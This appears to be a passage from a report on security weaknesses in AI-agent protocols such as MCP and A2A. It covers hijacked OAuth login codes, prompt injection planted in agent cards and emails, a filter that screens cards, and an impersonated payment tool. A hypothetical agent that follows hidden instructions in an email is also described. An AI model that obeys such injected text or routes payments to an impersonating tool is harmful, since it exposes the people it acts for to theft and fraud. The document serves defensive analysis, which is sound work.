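Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs to use a parts catalogue through a remote MCP server. A clerk logs in and approves the request. The catalogue's login server then sends a one-time code to the agent's return address, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token. The login server's operators can't know in advance which AI applications will connect, so many servers let any program register itself and its return address automatically.

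An attacker can also register, using their own return address, and send the clerk a link to the real login page. If the clerk approves, the code goes to the attacker. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any return address.

A protection called PKCE makes a stolen code useless to anyone who doesn't know a secret that the agent generates for each login. The agent sends only a hash of the secret at the start, then sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code. But 81 of the 119 servers let a client skip PKCE or use a weaker form. PKCE also wouldn't stop the attacker who registered a false address, because that attacker started the login and knows the secret.

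The 119 servers are about 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth, and they aren't a random sample. Zhou and colleagues chose servers with automatic registration because they could test those without asking each operator for access. They then had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. Since every server in the sample had automatic registration, it isn't surprising that flaws in it affected 97% of them. However, 102 of the servers also had other flaws, such as weak PKCE, so the result doesn't depend on registration alone.

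These flaws affect a single agent as much as a group of agents, because the weak point is the login between one client and one server.

### Few A2A agents are visible from outside

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) searched 36.1 million web domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains.

The count is probably too low. The researchers took their list of registered domains from a public web archive, so they would have missed a card at an address such as agents.example.com unless they also checked subdomains. They also accepted only cards with all eight fields that A2A version 1.0 requires. Older cards give the agent's address in a different field, so the researchers may have excluded working agents that hadn't updated. Many companies presumably keep their agents off the public internet. Even so, 310 is small beside the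 more than 150 organisations that back the protocol, which suggests that few agents were open to strangers.

Two people labelled every card independently and agreed 97% of the time. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The clearest case of manipulation was a card for a cryptocurrency service, whose description said that "Einstein should be the top recommendation", an attempt to win business rather than steal data. These counts don't show that hostile agents are rare, because the labellers judged only what each card said, and a dishonest credit firm can publish an ordinary card.

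The study doesn't report how many of the 310 cards were signed or required a login, although the cards have fields for both, so there is still no sound measurement of either for A2A.

One vendor's test of agent cards shows how little a small audit can prove. In *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, Pico scored every public card the author could find, and the only one that didn't get an F belonged to the author's own company. A fuller version of the test would have given that company's agent about five more points for replying with a request for payment, which has little to do with whether an agent is safe to use.

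#### Can software spot a bad card?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a filter called SECCARD, which checks a card before an orchestrator reads it. One part uses fixed rules to look for things like hidden characters and suspicious addresses. Another gives the card to a separate language model that has no tools.

The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the attacks that the researchers inserted into real cards and raised one false alarm on 60 harmless cards (1.7%). On the 310 unmodified cards, it flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would make it useless for admitting agents automatically.

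The supplier could still use the filter to decide which cards a person should review first. Nobody has tested whether it stops a real orchestrator from choosing a bad agent, or how well it works against an attacker who can try different wordings until one gets through.

### What the specifications require

MCP had no login rules when it came out in November 2024. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, the June revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them, and the November revision recommended a safer alternative to automatic registration. Zhou and colleagues think these rapid changes help explain the flaws, since many developers seem to have built only enough of the login to make it work.

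Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory in MCP, and Padilla describes it as optional. Both can be right, because a server doesn't have to require a login, but one that uses MCP's login system has to follow its OAuth rules.

| Protection | MCP, November 2025 revision | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a login | Optional | Optional |
| Checking that a token is meant for this server | Required with OAuth | Depends on the login method |
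| Using PKCE | Clients must use it, but servers only should insist on it | Depends on the login method |
| Showing who published a description | No standard method for tools | Signing is optional, checking is recommended |

The wording of the PKCE rule matters because an attacker's client will ignore a requirement to use PKCE, so the protection works only if the server refuses logins without it. Zhou and colleagues want MCP to make that refusal mandatory and to restrict the redirect URIs that a client can register.

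A2A's position on signatures hadn't changed when *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) consulted the specification on November 2, 2026. A2A does set some firm limits on access to tasks. According to Ghumare, knowing a task's identifier shouldn't be enough to read it, and a server should give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise an attacker could learn which identifiers are real by trying them and comparing the replies. These rules protect tasks but don't settle who owns a conversation, which is the gap A2ABreak found.

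#### Would a stateless MCP be safer?

An MCP connection traditionally begins with a handshake that establishes which features the client and server each support. The server can then store these details and give the client a session identifier. If the server accepts that identifier as proof of who is calling, anyone who copies it from a log can join the session.

MCP's maintainers have been moving the protocol towards a stateless core, in which each request contains everything the server needs to answer it. Attackers would then have no session identifier to steal, and the server would have to check the caller's credential on each request. The November 2025 revision still allows sessions, and existing servers will probably keep them for some time after any change.

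A half-finished order still has to be stored somewhere. If the server sends the details to the client and asks for them back with the next request, the client can change them. Zhou and colleagues found a version of this problem in logins that pass through a second service. Some servers put the return address in text that travels through the user's browser, and seven accepted the text after someone had altered it. An attacker could use this to have the login code sent to their own address. A stateless server can avoid the problem by signing whatever it sends out, or by keeping the details itself and checking who asks for them. The change would remove one kind of session theft, but developers would still have to protect the state.

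### Comparing four protocols

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). In Agora, agents agree on how to communicate by exchanging written protocol documents. ANP gives each agent a cryptographic identity that doesn't depend on a central registry.

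The researchers list twelve weaknesses, such as poor identity checks and missing protection against old versions, and rate each protocol on all of them. They give each weakness a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 3, then multiply:

risk = likelihood × impact

A result of 1 or 2 is low, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. None of the four protocols has a low risk throughout. MCP and Agora have the worst ratings while agents are running, including several high ones. A2A is mostly in the middle. ANP does best when agents first join a system, because its identities are hard to fake.

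The researchers based these ratings on their judgement of the specifications, not on incidents or reported flaws. A small change in judgement can change a rating. A weakness with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 2 scores 4, which is medium. If another expert raised the likelihood to 3, it would score 6, which is high.

Some of the reasons for the ratings are also out of date. The paper rates A2A partly on the claim that its agent cards are unsigned, but A2A has supported optional signatures since July 2025. The paper could reasonably have marked A2A down for making signing optional.

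ANP's good rating for identity doesn't really conflict with A2ASecBench, where all six attacks nearly always succeeded against ANP. ANP's identities make it hard to impersonate the supplier's usual credit firm, but a dishonest firm can have a valid identity of its own. A good identity rating is therefore little evidence that an agent will behave well.

#### The one experiment

Anbiaee and colleagues measured only one of the weaknesses, and only in MCP. They connected a client to two servers that each offered a payment tool with the same name. One server belonged to the approved payment company and the other to an attacker. The researchers counted how often the payment request went to the attacker's server.

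| How the client chose | Payments sent to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First tool on the list, approved company listed first | 0 |
| First tool on the list, attacker listed first | 100 |
| Best description, approved company's sounds more trustworthy | 0 |
| Best description, attacker's sounds more trustworthy | 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 |

A program with fixed rules, not a language model, chose the tool, so the results follow almost directly from the rules. A client that always takes the first tool will take the attacker's tool whenever it comes first, and the 52 is what we would expect from tossing a coin. The experiment shows that MCP doesn't prevent the mix-up, but it doesn't measure how often real clients make it.

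The manufacturer could avoid this problem by having its client identify each tool by its server's name as well as its own, and by fixing which server handles payments. It would need to do this even with a single agent, because the mix-up can happen when one agent is connected to two servers.

### What the disclosure record shows

Another measure of maturity is how quickly developers fix reported flaws. Fix times vary widely among the cases with known dates.

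| Flaw | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|
| Privileged agents in Google's ADK repository that a stranger could start | 4 days |
| SQL injection in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer | About 3 weeks |
| Running code through a shared Langflow flow | 47 days, for the finished version |
| Unsafe loading of LangGraph checkpoints | About 15 weeks |

Google could fix its problem by deleting files from its own repository, whereas LangChain had to change a library without breaking its customers' workflows, so these times aren't a ranking of the companies.

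The table also leaves out small projects, which make up much of the MCP ecosystem. Padilla reported 68 flaws to the developers of MCP servers, and 19 of those flaws were public by August 2026. Some developers fixed the problem within a day, some didn't reply for weeks, and others had abandoned their code while copies of it were still running. Padilla hasn't yet published overall response rates. A company that depends on a small MCP server should probably check whether anyone still maintains it before considering the average repair time.

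Disputes are also common, but a count of "rejected reports" would combine cases rejected for different reasons. Anthropic denied that MCP's way of starting local programs was a flaw, while Google rejected Louck's payment reports under the rules of its reward programme.

#### Do more CVEs mean worse software?

CVE counts are a poor measure of how secure these systems are. Zhou and colleagues' study led to nine CVEs, seven of them for the same mistake of accepting any return address at registration. Without the study, the servers would have had nine fewer CVEs and been just as weak. A project with no CVEs may be safe, but perhaps nobody has examined it, or its owner doesn't issue them. Microsoft and Google, for example, each fixed a flaw presented in the Black Hat talk without issuing a CVE.

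The units being counted also differ, since one advisory can cover several flaws. *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (Callahan, 2026) mentions VU#221883, an advisory on CrewAI from CERT/CC, a centre that helps researchers and vendors coordinate their response to flaws. It covers code execution, forged server requests and unauthorised file reading, all reachable through prompt injection. The paper also mentions two CVEs from May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, which let a crafted prompt run commands on the host machine. Simply counting entries would wrongly make Semantic Kernel look twice as bad as CrewAI.

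Callahan's article is a weak source for the details. It says that the Langflow flaw CISA added to its catalogue in July 2026 was the first for any AI agent platform, but CISA had already added another Langflow flaw in May 2025. Teams that use CrewAI or Semantic Kernel are better off checking the advisories for the affected versions.

The causes of a framework's flaws reveal more about its security maturity than the number of flaws. Two Langflow flaws a year apart led to the same Python call, which is stronger evidence of a problem in the code than a long list of unrelated bugs from a thorough review. Evidence that criminals are using a flaw also matters more than whether it has a CVE, and Langflow has the worst record of criminal use among the frameworks covered here.

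Surveys of "AI agent incidents" have the same problem with definitions, and readers usually have less information about what the company counted. Suppose the manufacturer's agent receives 1,000 emails with hidden instructions in a year and follows one of them, but a payment rule stops it before any money leaves. The manufacturer could truthfully report 1,000 incidents, one incident or none. If the survey comes from a vendor that sells protection, the wording of the question deserves at least as much attention as the percentage.

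### Checklists and standards

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web security risks, published a list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Two of its ten entries deal directly with systems like the one in the bracket purchase. "Insecure inter-agent communication" covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or misuse because the agents don't properly check who sent them or what they mean. "Cascading failures" covers a single fault that grows as it spreads from one agent to the next. For example, a false credit report could lead the quoting agent to offer generous terms, and other agents could then order materials and book transport based on that quote.

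The list is useful for checking that a design hasn't overlooked something, but a place on it doesn't show how often a problem occurs. The entry on cascading failures is harder to act on. A developer can test whether an agent accepts a forged message, but finding out how far a false credit report would spread requires testing the whole chain, which no single company in the bracket purchase can do.

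NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but its guidance on agent identity is still unfinished, as are the IETF's identity drafts. NIST's first identity project leaves out other companies' agents, so the manufacturer may get official guidance for its own reading and paying agents well before it gets any for dealing with the supplier's agents.
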